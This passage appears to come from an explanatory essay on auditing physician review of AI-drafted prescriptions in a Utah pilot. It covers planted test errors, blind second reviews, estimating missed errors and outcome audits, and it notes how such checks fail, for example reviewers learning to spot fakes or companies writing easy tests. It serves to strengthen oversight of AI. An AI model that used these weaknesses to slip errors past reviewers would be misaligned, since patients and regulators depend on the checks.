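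Utah could add invented patients to a physician's queue, such as a woman whose notes mention a pregnancy the AI overlooked, and block their prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy. Some of these patients would need sound prescriptions, because a physician who rejected everything would catch every planted error. If each check takes three minutes, 100 invented patients would take five hours of a physician's time.

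Small tests are imprecise. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71–87%. Companies could reach that precision sooner by pooling results across physicians, although this might hide one careless reviewer among several good ones.

Planting errors also changes how people search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers would therefore catch a larger share of errors in a test week full of planted ones than during the rest of the year. Planting a few errors every week avoids this and may also keep reviewers alert to real ones.

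The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. A company that writes its own tests has a reason to make them easy, so the state or an outside auditor should write them, and could start with mistakes the AI has made.

A planted draft tests only the physician. Utah could test the whole service by having actors describe symptoms to the app. Undercover US investigators test airport security in a similar way, and leaked results in 2015 showed that they had carried mock weapons or explosives through in 67 of 70 tests. Actors cost more than planted drafts, but they can expose questions that the AI fails to ask.

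### Blind second reviews

A second physician can check real cases, which solves the problem of unrealistic fakes. She should judge each case before seeing the AI's answer or her colleague's. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron showed how much such knowledge can matter. They gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that they had each declared a match years earlier, but told them the prints came from a notorious FBI misidentification. Only one still called them a match.

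Two blind reviews can also be used to estimate how many errors both physicians missed. Suppose the first physician finds 12 errors in a batch of prescriptions and the second finds 10, with six errors found by both. The first caught six of the second's 10, so his catch rate is about 60%. If the 12 errors he found are 60% of the total, there were about 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about four that neither found.

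This works only if the two physicians miss errors independently. If both overlook the same difficult cases, those errors never enter the calculation, and both physicians look better than they are. Adding more physicians won't reveal a pregnancy that the patient didn't mention if they all read the same questionnaire. Physicians also disagree about which prescriptions are sound, so somebody must decide which objections were right. In the Doctronic pilot, the second physician approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had not approved.

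Nolla's first stage could supply the data for this estimate with almost no extra work, since the FAQ already requires two physicians for every prescription. Utah would only have to hide each physician's verdict from the other and publish how often they found the same errors.

### Following what happens to patients

Outcomes can reveal errors that reviewers lacked the information to catch. An auditor with access to later medical records could count the patients who were already pregnant when Nolla's AI prescribed for them, regardless of what they had told the app.

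Waiting for complaints is a poor way to find harm. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (David Classen and colleagues, 2011) compared ways of finding harm in 795 patients' records from three American hospitals. Staff had voluntarily reported four adverse events, while reviewers who searched the records for warning signs found 354. Utah's early finding of no serious incidents rests on reports from Doctronic and the public, so it is weaker evidence than a search of patients' records would be.

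Outcome audits are slow, though, and they need patients' consent and access to records held elsewhere. Serious harm from acne creams is also rare. If 2% of prescriptions were wrong and one wrong prescription in 100 caused serious harm, Nolla would see one case in 5,000 patients on average. Milder outcomes are more common but harder to interpret, because tretinoin irritates many people's skin even when a doctor was right to prescribe it. The auditor would need to compare Nolla's patients with similar patients of human doctors, and some patients who did badly may have left the service without saying why.

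### What patients could learn from a test

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from implying in its advertising that the state endorses its AI. Using a physician's name requires similar care, because "reviewed by a physician" describes a procedure without indicating how well it works. Utah's draft law for 2027 would at least require a "meaningful review" to cover the specific output for the specific patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

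A statement like "Our physicians caught 8 of 10 planted errors" is more useful. Stating accuracy can increase people's use of advice, so a company with good reviewers would also have a reason to publish the figure. But ten cases are too few, and some patients might think the statement means two in ten prescriptions are wrong.

A patient mainly needs to know how often an approved prescription is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong, and that physicians catch 80% of those and approve 95% of the sound ones. About one approved prescription in 90 would then be wrong, compared with one in 20 without review. Once physicians check only a sample, the error rate for unchecked prescriptions goes back to one in 20. Nolla should therefore also tell each patient whether a physician reviewed their prescription before the pharmacy received it.
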